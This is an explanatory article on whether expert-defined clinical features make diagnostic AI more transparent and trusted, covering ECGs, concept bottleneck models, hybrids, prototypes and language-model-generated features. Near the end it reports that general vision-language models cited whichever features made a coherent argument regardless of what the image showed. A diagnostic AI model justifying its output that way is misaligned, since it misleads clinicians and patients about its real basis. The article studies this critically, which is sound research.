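# Do expert-defined features make diagnostic AI more transparent and better trusted?

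## Expert features, transparency and trust: the background

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) systems take in medical data, such as a heart tracing, a skin photograph or a scan, and return a likely diagnosis. Most systems that analyze signals and images are neural networks, whose calculations can involve millions of numbers that no clinician can interpret as reasons. One proposed remedy is to use expert-defined features ("expert features"), which are findings or measurements that clinicians have already named and defined, such as an irregular lesion border or a heartbeat complex wider than 120 milliseconds. Some systems show these features next to the diagnosis, and others compute the diagnosis from them. Developers hope that the features will make the system more transparent and that clinicians will trust it more. Even if both happen, clinicians may not catch more of the system's mistakes.

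### A premature heartbeat, explained twice

An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity. In a normal beat, a small bump called the P wave marks the activation of the upper chambers (the atria), and a sharp spike called the QRS complex marks the activation of the lower chambers (the ventricles). A premature ventricular contraction is an early beat that starts in a ventricle. In *Premature ventricular contractions*, Scorza and Santangeli (2026) describe its usual appearance as an early QRS complex that typically lasts more than 120 milliseconds, has no P wave before it, and is generally followed by a compensatory pause.

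Suppose a program labels one beat in a ten-second ECG tracing "premature ventricular contraction" and explains the label with a heatmap, a colour overlay that marks the regions with the most influence on the program's output. A red patch covers the early beat. The cardiologist can see that something in that part of the tracing mattered, but not whether it was the spike's width, height or timing, or a burst of electrical noise.

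Now suppose the program lists three findings instead: no P wave, a QRS complex of 150 milliseconds, and a full compensatory pause. Barmak, Krak and colleagues (2024), in *Toward explainable deep learning in healthcare through transition matrix and user-friendly features*, turned these three criteria into explicit rules in order to translate a network's internal numbers into cardiologists' terms. A cardiologist can check each finding against the tracing. The pause takes a little arithmetic. As *An Automated System for ECG Arrhythmia Detection Using Machine Learning Techniques* explains, the heart's natural pacemaker still fires on schedule after the early beat, but the ventricles have only just contracted and cannot respond. The heart skips one beat and then resumes on time, so the intervals before and after the early beat add up to two normal intervals:

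RR(previous) + RR(next) ≈ 2 × RR(normal)

where RR is the time from one QRS peak to the next. If normal beats come 800 milliseconds apart and the early beat arrives after 500, the next should follow 1,100 milliseconds later. An early beat from the atria usually gives a smaller sum. A measured pause of 850 milliseconds would therefore count against the program's label, and the cardiologist would have something definite to dispute. A finding with a definition can be false, and a clinician can discover that it is false. Nobody can do that with a red patch.

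These definitions are not strict, however. A full compensatory pause helps to identify a ventricular beat but "is not mandatory", according to *Association Between Psychosocial Stress and Premature Ventricular Contractions During the Recovery Phase*. When several premature beats come in a row, the sum above makes sense only for the last one, and Barmak and colleagues calculate it only for that beat. Clinicians need to know that a display reading "no full compensatory pause" does not settle the diagnosis.

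Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, trained a network to predict a patient's sex from an ECG and showed its heatmaps to two practising physicians. The physicians read QRS complexes one at a time, so they expected the heatmaps to highlight the same part of each one. The heatmaps usually didn't, and neither physician could link the highlighted areas to any consistent part of the waveform. Their confidence in the network fell. The study had only two readers, and it was a hard test for heatmaps because doctors cannot tell sex from an ECG and so had no findings of their own to compare with the highlighted areas. But heatmaps have also done poorly on diagnoses that doctors make routinely. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes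 a comparison of seven heatmap methods with human experts on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from X-rays, in which the experts did better.

### Networks, heatmaps and two kinds of explanation

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the output to the next layer. During training, software compares the network's outputs with known answers on thousands of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A classifier is any program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "normal beat" or "premature ventricular contraction".

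Shortly before its output, a neural network classifier computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. The embedding in Barmak and colleagues' ECG network has 8,192 entries, and nobody designed any of them to mean "P wave absent". Information about the P wave may be spread across hundreds of entries, or it may be missing because the network learned to predict the right label without it.

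Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, finds where a chosen layer inside the network responds most strongly in favour of a given label, then stretches the resulting pattern over the input. The last suitable layer in the network of Storås and colleagues had only five units, too coarse for a usable picture, so they drew their heatmaps from the layer before it.

A heatmap is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it for a model that has no built-in explanation. SHAP, another common post-hoc method, divides the credit for a prediction among the input variables. The alternative is explanation by design, where the model itself is readable, as with a short decision tree or a risk score that a doctor can add up by hand. Many writers call such models "interpretable" and use "explainable" for models that need post-hoc explanations, but the usage is loose. *Deep learning interpretability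 in neuroimaging* finds no formal definition of either word in the field.

Expert features appear on both sides of this divide. A developer can estimate "wide QRS complex" from a finished network's embedding, or build a network that must first predict "wide QRS complex" and then compute the diagnosis from that prediction. Both systems may display the same finding, but in the finished network, QRS width may have played no part in the diagnosis. Recent systems can also describe the findings in prose. The instructions in *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) supply each beat's label and ask for the features that "justify" it, and the resulting text cites P waves, QRS width and intervals down to the millisecond. Because the label is already supplied, such a justification can be correct about the heartbeat without showing how a classifier would have reached that label.

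In some fields, studies still rarely explain their models' predictions. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanations in only 18.8% of studies, and most of those relied on Grad-CAM.

### Where the features come from

Medicine has many named findings because doctors needed them to teach and compare notes long before anyone trained a neural network. Dermatologists who examine moles through a dermoscope, a lit magnifier, look for asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours, an atypical pigment network or a blue-white veil. Radiologists use BI-RADS terms to describe the shape and margin of a breast mass and the form of calcium deposits, then assign a category for the level of suspicion. They use a similar system, PI-RADS, for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the prostate, scoring the likelihood of significant cancer from 1 to 5.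 Pathologists examine prostate tissue under the microscope and grade it by Gleason patterns, which record how far the glands have lost their normal structure.

Checklists are one form of such knowledge. *Medical-informed machine learning* (Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna, 2024) also lists diagnostic rules, thresholds that divide a continuous measurement into "low", "normal" and "elevated", and hierarchies of disease codes. These forms differ in how much judgement they require. Two people reading the same tracing will agree closely on the width of a QRS complex, but two pathologists can assign the same tissue to different Gleason patterns, and a network trained on such labels also learns the disagreement.

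### Transparency, trust and reliance

"Transparency" covers both how faithfully an explanation reflects what the model computed and whether the clinician understands it. A printout of every weight in a network is perfectly faithful but no use to a clinician, while an explanation that lists three familiar findings is easy to understand but may be unfaithful. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of an unfaithful explanation from criminal justice. If a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data, an analyst could write a rule based on race that reproduces most of the model's predictions, even though the model doesn't use race.

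Trust is a clinician's stated willingness to depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. Reliance is the clinician's actual use of the advice, measured by how often the final diagnosis agrees with it or how often the clinician changes an answer after seeing it. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn against treating evidence for one such property as evidence for another, and they want studies to count detected errors as well as gather clinicians' opinions.

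The measures can give different results, as an invented example shows. A clinician makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses with advice from a system that is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20, first without expert features and then with them.

| | Without features | With features |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Correct advice followed (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong advice overruled (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
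| Agreement with the system (of 100) | 78 | 92 |
| Correct final diagnoses (of 100) | 82 | 84 |

With expert-defined features, the clinician trusts the system more, relies on it more and is slightly more accurate, but catches half as many of its errors. The accuracy gain comes entirely from following correct advice more often, so if the clinician's habits stay the same, it disappears once the system errs in a quarter of cases. At a hospital where the system errs in 40 cases out of 100, the clinician would average 76.5 correct diagnoses without the features and 70.5 with them.

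The drop from 12 to 6 would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without sufficient checking. Expert features could plausibly make this worse, because a list of familiar findings resembles a colleague's reasoning. Nasarian, Alizadehsani and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare*, cite studies of human-computer interaction in which too much transparency made users worse at finding serious model errors, perhaps because the information overwhelmed them. They also describe confirmation bias, in which people tend to assume that the model used the feature they consider important. Expert features could just as plausibly reduce automation bias, since a clinician who sees "P wave absent" might look at the tracing, find a P wave and reject the diagnosis. Experiments are needed to determine which happens more often.

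Balanced accuracy, a common statistic in reader studies of melanoma, is the average of the accuracy on diseased cases and the accuracy on healthy ones. It prevents a program from scoring well just by always giving the most common answer. Among 1,000 moles of which 50 are melanomas, a program that calls every mole harmless is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 0% on the melanomas and 100% on the harmless moles.

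Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels after removing the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of cases with matching labels, and Pₑ is the share that would match if each party assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a network and a cardiologist each call 10 of 100 beats premature, but only 5 of those beats are the same. They also both call 85 beats normal, so they agree on 90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Kappa compares only labels, so two parties can score 1 even if they reached every label in different ways.

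### Readable models or thorough testing?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions engineers should build readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones ("black boxes"). A post-hoc explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, while one that matches 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which cases those are. Heatmaps show where the network responded but leave the user to guess what it did there. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. Black boxes also raise a practical worry in medicine, where one network for reading X-rays had picked up the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine and had no bearing on the anatomy. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025)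 likewise argues that such shortcuts can stay hidden until they cause errors in practice.

The usual objection to readable models is that they diagnose less accurately. Rudin calls a necessary trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, and reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reply that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall. That is true, but the two could be equally accurate, and the argument concerns the best algorithm that could exist rather than the best that a team can find with a few thousand patients. With limited data, a sensible constraint can help. In a diabetes case study by Sirocchi and colleagues, some models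 with built-in clinical knowledge outperformed purely data-driven ones. A measured loss of accuracy is more damaging to Rudin's position. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per variable. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The gap is small, though across a large screening programme it could mean missed cases. The same study found that post-hoc explanations recovered most of what the readable model would have shown.

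An accurate model can give reasons that look wrong, whether it is readable or a black box. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients with known causes of kidney disease and trained a model that predicted the disease well. Its explanations ranked an insulin prescription as the strongest predictor, although insulin had no causal effect in the simulation. The prescription was a proxy for diabetes, which was missing from the model's data. The explanations also tied older age to lower risk, the reverse of the true effect, because the data covered only people already in hospital. A clinician who judged this model by whether its reasons looked sensible might have wrongly rejected it. The problem seems milder for many diagnostic findings, because clinicians are used to reasoning from signs. For example, a wide QRS complex is a sign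 of a premature ventricular contraction, not a cause of it.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that thorough validation, meaning tests of the system's performance on varied patients and in varied settings, protects patients better than explanations do. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, the three accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but deny that they help with an individual patient, because a clinician often cannot tell whether a single explanation is sensible and falls back on unwarranted intuition. Others who favour validation over explanation note that doctors prescribe lithium and acetaminophen on evidence that they work, without fully knowing how. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration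 of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* similarly argues that bedside interpretability is unnecessary for every model, provided that developers document how they built the model and test it rigorously.

Cinà and colleagues reply that explanations can be used alongside thorough evaluation, which should happen anyway. Trials can also go out of date or enrol unrepresentative patients, and a network can lose accuracy when its input data change. A clinician who can inspect the reasons for a network's output may notice a failure that did not occur in the trial. They add that the objection about single patients applies mainly to images. A doctor who recognises a kidney in a highlighted patch of pixels cannot know that the network responded to a kidney, because the patch has no fixed meaning. Doctors know what a blood glucose value means and can weigh it against everything else known about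 the patient.

That reply is probably the best general argument for expert features, which turn pixels and voltages into values of the second sort. The argument holds only if the displayed values are faithful and clinicians notice when they are wrong. Blackman and Veerapen doubt that clinicians will notice, citing evidence that they struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. They would base trust on the quality of a system's training and its measured performance, so long as a clinician makes the final decision. Their review of 34 publications found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend towards one over time.

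In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote treats opacity as a problem insofar as it threatens a model's performance on new patients or the quality of the decisions that clinicians and models make together. Validation most directly tests performance on new patients. To test joint decisions, Stan and colleagues propose comparing clinicians with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same. Such tests are scarce in at least one field, chronic kidney disease. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review from October 2026, found no study that had comprehensively validated its explanations with clinicians.

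## How expert features are built into a neural network

Whether a wrong feature leads to a wrong diagnosis depends on how the developers connected the two. Some systems calculate the diagnosis only from the displayed features. Others also use the image directly. In some, the features are a separate output that the system doesn't use to make the diagnosis.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named features and then computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone. ("Concept" is the machine-learning word for a human-named feature that a model learns to detect.) In symbols,

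y = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g is a neural network (the encoder) that turns the image into a short list of feature values, and f is a second, usually much smaller model (the predictor) that turns the list into a diagnosis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name. The idea was older, but ordinary networks had overtaken the early versions in accuracy. Their recipe for converting an ordinary network is short: resize one layer so that it has one unit per feature, and add a training penalty whenever a unit's value departs from the clinicians' label for that feature.

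Suppose a model for skin lesions detects an atypical pigment network (a), an irregular border (b) and a blue-white veil (c), each on a scale from 0 to 1, and its predictor uses these invented weights:

score = −2 + 2.0a + 1.5b + 1.0c

probability of melanoma = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

For one mole the encoder outputs a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The score is −2 + 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55. Most of the evidence for melanoma comes from the pigment network, a. A dermatologist who looks again and sees a normal network can set a to 0, which lowers the score to −1.6 and the probability to 0.17. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. A wrong correction affects the result just as directly. If the dermatologist leaves a at 0.9 and mistakenly sets c, the veil, to 1, the probability rises to 0.75.

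Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training they fit g and f separately, and f learns from the clinicians' own feature labels. In sequential training they fit g first and then fit f to g's outputs, so that f can adjust to g's usual errors. In joint training they fit both at once by minimising

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

Here yᵢ is the correct diagnosis for training image xᵢ, and cᵢⱼ is the clinicians' label for feature j in that image. L_Y is the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, L_C is the penalty for a wrong feature value, and λ sets how much feature errors count. With λ close to zero, the result is an ordinary network with clinical names attached to one of its layers. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that its results depend heavily on the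 choice of λ. Joint training also favors networks that encode extra information about the diagnosis in the feature values, a problem known as leakage.

Koh and colleagues tested all three schemes on 36,369 knee X-rays. The models predicted a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of osteoarthritis, and radiologists had also rated ten features, including joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. Root mean square error, which measures the typical size of an error in grade units, was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. But the knee task suits the method unusually well, because radiologists assess the grade directly from these features. On photographs of 200 bird species,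 where the 112 plumage and body features provided less of the information needed for identification, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of birds, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%.

The same team simulated interventions by having software replace the predicted knee features with the radiologists' ratings. Correcting two of the ten features cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Because software made the corrections, the experiment doesn't show how well people choose and make them. It did show a drawback of joint training. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true values, which means that its "bone spur" unit no longer represented bone spurs as a radiologist would expect. The independent model gained the most when all ten features were corrected, because its predictor had learned from true values.

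Even in a strict bottleneck, a clinician may not be able to follow the last step. The predictor in the knee model was a small three-layer neural network, so a radiologist would know which ten numbers went in but not how they combined. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) say a model has "representation interpretability" if its prediction uses only named quantities, and "functional interpretability" if a person can read the formula that combines them. The melanoma example above has both. A simpler formula can make interventions less helpful, though. Koh and colleagues found this when they replaced the three-layer predictor with a linear one, and they could not explain why.

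They also tried to recover the ten features from an ordinary network after training, as Barmak and colleagues did with their transition matrix. The recovered features had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' ratings, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. A network apparently represents features such as joint space narrowing less well when it isn't trained to represent them.

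### Hybrids with an unnamed channel

A bottleneck is limited by its list of features, and clinical lists have gaps. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that radiologists sometimes worry about a breast lesion because of subtle cues, even when each of its features looks benign. Hybrid models address these gaps by using unnamed learned features alongside the expert ones to make the diagnosis.

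Shen, Han and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, built a hybrid called HSCNN for lung nodules, which are small spots on computed tomography (CT) scans that may be cancerous. The first layers process a 40-millimetre cube around the nodule. Their output goes to five branches, which predict calcification, margin sharpness, roundness, solidity and contrast with the surroundings. The radiologist sees these five findings and a malignancy score. The layer that computes the score receives the output of the first layers and of an intermediate layer in each branch, but not the five displayed findings. A radiologist who disagrees with "sharp margin" therefore cannot change the score by correcting that label.

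HSCNN reached an AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.847 for the same network without the five branches. The gain was small but appeared in all four test splits. The network's judgements of the features were less reliable. It judged roundness correctly 55% of the time, although always answering "not round" would have been correct for 54% of the nodules. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the network got four of the five features wrong but still correctly called the nodule benign. In another, it got all five right but called a benign nodule malignant, so a radiologist could have checked every finding on the display and found no error. The reference labels were radiologists' ratings of suspicion, not biopsy results. The team also had to drop spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge) and lobulation because of labelling errors in the dataset, although both are associated with cancer.

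Later hybrids mix the two kinds of feature more thoroughly. *Effectively fusing clinical knowledge and AI knowledge for reliable lung nodule diagnosis* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that predicts eight radiologist attributes and a first diagnosis in parallel, then fuses everything in a second stage to refine the diagnosis.

To see what the unnamed channel does to an explanation, take the mole from the bottleneck example again, with smaller weights on the expert features and a learned contribution u:

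score = −2 + 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.2c + u

If u is 1.76, the score is again 0.2 and the probability again 0.55. The dermatologist sees the same three findings and the same result as before. But setting a to 0 now lowers the probability only to 0.46, because the evidence that matters is in u, which nobody can inspect. The problem is worse if u partly encodes the pigment network. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a direct channel from image to diagnosis might use the same feature that the user is trying to correct.

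Debot and Marra measure how much a hybrid relies on its learned, unnamed channel by running the hybrid twice, once normally and once with that channel cut off from the image, and counting how often the two predictions agree. They tested five hybrid designs on celebrity photographs and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Hybrids trained purely for accuracy relied heavily on the unnamed channel, even on the digit task, where the named features contain all the information needed. Much of this reliance was avoidable. When Debot and Marra added a training penalty for disagreement between the two runs, a linear hybrid that judged whether a face looked young scored 84.75% instead of 84.94%, and its largest weights moved to named features such as grey hair. The loss in score may differ for medical images, but the experiment shows that a hybrid can ignore useful expert features simply because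 nothing in its training discourages it.

Some of the reliance on the learned channel also comes from using a linear predictor, which can only add up evidence. If a diagnosis applies when exactly one of two findings is present, no set of weights on those two findings will reproduce it, so a hybrid with a linear predictor has to get the combination from the learned channel. Choosing a simple formula for readability can therefore make the model depend more on inputs that nobody can interpret.

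*Explainable medical image analysis by leveraging human-interpretable features through mutual information minimization* tries to keep the two sets of features apart. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another:

I(C; Z) = Σ p(c, z) log [ p(c, z) / (p(c) p(z)) ]

where C stands for the expert features, Z for the learned ones, and the sum runs over all their possible values. It is zero when the two are statistically independent. Minimising it during training discourages the learned features from duplicating the expert ones, so a correction to "irregular border" should not run up against a second, hidden copy of the border. The resulting hybrid matched human performance on skin-lesion images while using both sets of features.

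Debot and Marra argue that separation solves only half of the problem. It removes copies of the named features from the learned channel, but the diagnosis may still depend mostly on what remains there. For example, a surgical ink mark could be unrelated to a mole's border and colours and still affect the result. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) tests for this more directly by feeding random values into the learned channel. If the expert features are sufficient for the task and the model uses them, its accuracy should stay about the same.

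A proposal from October 2026 takes the opposite approach and makes use of the overlap. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, model the expert and learned features together as one multivariate Gaussian distribution, which records how each value tends to vary with the others. When a user corrects some features, the standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian updates the expected value of the learned ones:

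E[z | c] = μ_z + Σ_zc Σ_cc⁻¹ (c − μ_c)

The μ terms are averages, Σ_zc holds the covariances between learned and expert features, and Σ_cc holds those among the expert features. In the mole example, if u tends to be high when the pigment network is atypical, setting a to 0 also lowers u. If u fell from 1.76 to 0.6, the probability would be 0.21, close to what the strict bottleneck gave. On several benchmarks with incomplete feature lists, the method predicted better than competing models and still responded well to corrections. The system responds more to the dermatologist's corrections, but the dermatologist still cannot interpret u.

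Developers can also use calculated measurements, instead of learned features, to capture what the expert features miss. *Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) describes ConRad, a lung-nodule model that combines eight features predicted by a bottleneck network with 107 "radiomic" features, which software calculates from the outlined nodule using fixed formulas for shape, brightness and texture. The best version classified 89.7% of 854 nodules correctly, against 89.1% for an ordinary network, a difference of about five nodules. A version that selected just 12 features reached 89.6%. Adding learned features from the ordinary network lowered accuracy for four of the five classifiers tested, so on this dataset the learned features added little useful information. However, Brocki and Chung had excluded nodules that radiologists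 rated as indeterminate, and subtle extra cues would be most useful in those cases.

ConRad bases its diagnosis only on defined quantities, but not all of them are expert features in the usual sense. A radiologist can look at the scan and dispute a finding of "spiculated margin". A statistic computed from a grey-level co-occurrence matrix has an exact formula, but it may mean little to a clinician, as Brocki and Chung acknowledge.

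### Prototypes: comparing with annotated examples

A finding such as "spiculated margin" is easier to check if the system also shows where it found the spikes and what it compared them with. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, built this into a model for breast masses on mammograms. The model uses prototypes, small patches of training images that each represent one type of margin. The final version has 11 prototypes: four for circumscribed (well-defined) margins, three for indistinct ones and four for spiculated ones.

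The network divides a new image into a 14 × 14 grid and computes an embedding for each square. It then measures the squared distance d between each square and each prototype and converts it to a similarity:

s = log [ (d + 1) / (d + ε) ]

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A square that nearly coincides with a prototype gets a high value. The model averages the highest similarities for each prototype, combines the averages into one score for each margin type, and computes malignancy from those three scores alone:

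malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

A final step rescales this to a probability. The radiologist sees the new mass with the matching region highlighted, the training image it resembles, and how much each match contributed. Barnett and colleagues trained the malignancy step last, without changing the earlier ones, so the system is in effect a sequential bottleneck whose encoder also displays the matching images.

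The formula is short enough for a radiologist to read and dispute. It treats an indistinct margin as evidence against cancer, which Barnett and colleagues regard as consistent with medical knowledge. But an example report from Harmanani and colleagues describes a mass with spiculated and indistinct margins as highly suggestive of malignancy. A radiologist could raise this objection before the system was used on patients, which would not be possible with an ordinary network.

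Prototypes can respond to the wrong part of an image. To prevent this, a radiologist marked the pixels that showed the margin in 30 of the training images, and training penalised prototypes that responded elsewhere. With this penalty, 94% of the strongest response fell inside the lesion, compared with 51% for an earlier prototype method and 45% for a Grad-CAM heatmap of an ordinary network. Only 41% fell on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked, compared with 21% to 24% for the alternatives. The network also matches patches by the distance between their embeddings, and two patches may be close for a reason that a radiologist cannot see in the images.

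The model's AUC for malignancy was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network and 0.91 for the radiologists' estimates, but the test set was small and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. A bigger limitation is that the team excluded 620 of the original 1,136 masses, 579 of them because other tissue obscured their margins. Such masses usually need further imaging, so excluding them makes sense clinically, but the model doesn't cover more than half of the original dataset.

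Prototypes do not need clinical names. The models in *XAI for Skin Cancer Detection with Prototypes and Non-Expert Supervision* (2024) match parts of a lesion to parts of known melanomas and harmless moles, and people without dermatological training can help by selecting the relevant prototypes. This kept the prototypes within the lesion's boundary. The dermatologist still has to work out what the matched parts have in common, much as with a heatmap.

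### Fixed clinical rules

Developers can write the predictor f by hand as a rule instead of training it. The three ECG criteria for a premature ventricular contraction form such a rule. A melanoma rule can be as simple as requiring at least two suspicious criteria. The clinician already knows the rule and sees the detected features, and the diagnosis depends on nothing else, so the clinician can predict how correcting a feature will affect the diagnosis. Because the rule isn't fitted to data, it can't pick up statistical shortcuts, but the network that detects the features still can.

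Fixed rules are also brittle. If a rule counts a QRS complex as wide only above 120 milliseconds, a network that measures a 121-millisecond complex as 119 will miss it, whereas a learned predictor's score would barely change. Rules written for teaching also leave things out, as the optional compensatory pause illustrates. In *Minimizing false negative rate in melanoma detection* (2021), five hand-designed classifiers, including ones for border irregularity, blue-white veil and colour asymmetry, fed a "committee" that learned from data how to weigh their votes. The whole-image classifier did best on its own. The classifiers for named features mainly helped a human expert understand the result.

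Recent skin-lesion systems tend to display the diagnostic checklist without using it to make the diagnosis. Ilyosbekov (2025), in *MelanomaNet*, reports 85.61% accuracy across nine diagnostic categories for a neural network with four aids to interpretation, including an automatic assessment of the ABCDE criteria (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution) shown beside the network's answer. *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments* (2026) suggests another hybrid, which would combine ABCD features with a network's pattern recognition.

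A readable rule can also lack clinical meaning. *A novel explainable AI framework for medical image classification* uses decision trees to extract "human-readable" rules, but the rules refer to statistics of a network's internal features, such as their mean and skewness. A doctor could follow every step of such a rule without knowing whether it made medical sense.

Harmanani and colleagues hand the rule to a language model. Their system, MedCBR, predicts 15 BI-RADS features and a probability of cancer from a breast image. A language model then receives the features, the probability and the relevant guideline text, and writes a justification. The radiologist gets a paragraph that explains which findings point to cancer and how the guideline ranks them. The equations are less reassuring:

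diagnosis = q(h), features = g(h), explanation = R(diagnosis, features, guideline)

where h is the image's embedding. The diagnosis comes straight from the embedding and would be the same if every predicted feature were wrong. Koh and colleagues had noted that in a model of this shape, with features and diagnosis as parallel outputs, correcting a feature does nothing to the diagnosis.

MedCBR's evaluation also shows that a model can explain its diagnoses well and still be inaccurate. A radiologist scored 20 cases on whether the text interpreted each feature correctly, combined the features coherently and assigned the right BI-RADS category. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model that worked from the ultrasound image and the guideline, scored 100%, 100% and 98%, but it detected only 30% of the cancers and identified none of the benign lesions as benign. MedCBR scored slightly lower for its reasoning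 but detected 82.5% of the cancers. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that the general models name whichever features make the argument most coherent, whether or not the image shows them.

### Features proposed by a language model

Every design described so far needs someone to label the features in training images. Since about 2023, many developers have tried to avoid this with two ready-made tools. A language model answers a question such as "What visual features distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole?" with a list of phrases. An image-text model, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, then scores how well each phrase fits a new image. These scores replace the expert feature values, and a linear predictor computes the diagnosis from them. *Aligning Human Knowledge with Visual Concepts* (2024) describes a framework of this kind that accepts diagnostic criteria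 from either a language model such as GPT-4 or human experts.

Concept scores from an image-text model look the same on the screen as those from a conventional concept bottleneck model, but they measure something different. A conventional encoder learns "irregular border" from images in which a clinician labelled the border. An image-text score reflects how closely the image resembles pictures whose captions contain similar words. Captions that mention irregular borders may mostly accompany melanomas, in which case the score would partly measure how much the image looks like a melanoma.

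On breast images, machine-generated features can perform much worse than features labelled by radiologists. Harmanani and colleagues compared several designs on ultrasound images with biopsy results. A bottleneck with radiologist-labelled features and a strong pretrained encoder had an AUC of 0.918, while a "label-free" bottleneck with machine-generated features had 0.600, not far above chance. On mammograms the figures were 0.818 and 0.700. A newer label-free method, which adapts the image-text model to medical images, raised the label-free AUC to 0.879 on ultrasound and 0.756 on mammograms. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that web-trained models perform poorly on findings that depend on the physics of the imaging method, such as how strongly tissue reflects ultrasound.

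Developers can take the vocabulary from radiologists' reports instead of having a language model invent it. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, extracted 376,194 distinct observations from the reports of 38,317 patients with CT scans. Their system, ACT, measures how similar a new scan is to each observation and summarises the result in 5,120 numbers. For each of 221 diagnoses in patients' records, a linear model makes a prediction from these numbers. ACT then ranks the observations by how closely they align with that model, so a radiologist can see which are most associated with the prediction. Because 5,120 numbers cannot keep 376,194 observations separate, the top-ranked observation is better understood as the nearest available description than as the sole reason for the prediction.

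The top phrases were often strange. Only 97 different observations ranked first across the 221 diagnoses, and one phrase about calcified arteries ranked first for 20 of them, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcified arteries are common in older patients, so the linear models were probably using them as a proxy for age or general ill health. Still, every phrase came from a real radiology report, and the predictions were better than those of a competing CT model. Wu and colleagues then restricted the system to observations that clinicians had specified as relevant evidence for each diagnosis. Across the 86 diagnoses where this was possible, the average AUC was 0.751 with the restriction and 0.741 without it, so excluding the other observations did not reduce average performance.

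*MedConcept* (2026) relies even less on clinicians. It searches a trained model's embeddings of three-dimensional scans for recurring patterns, without a predefined list of features, then names each pattern with the closest term in a medical vocabulary. A language model checks whether the names agree with the radiology report. Having clinicians curate the vocabulary and validate the results is planned for future work.

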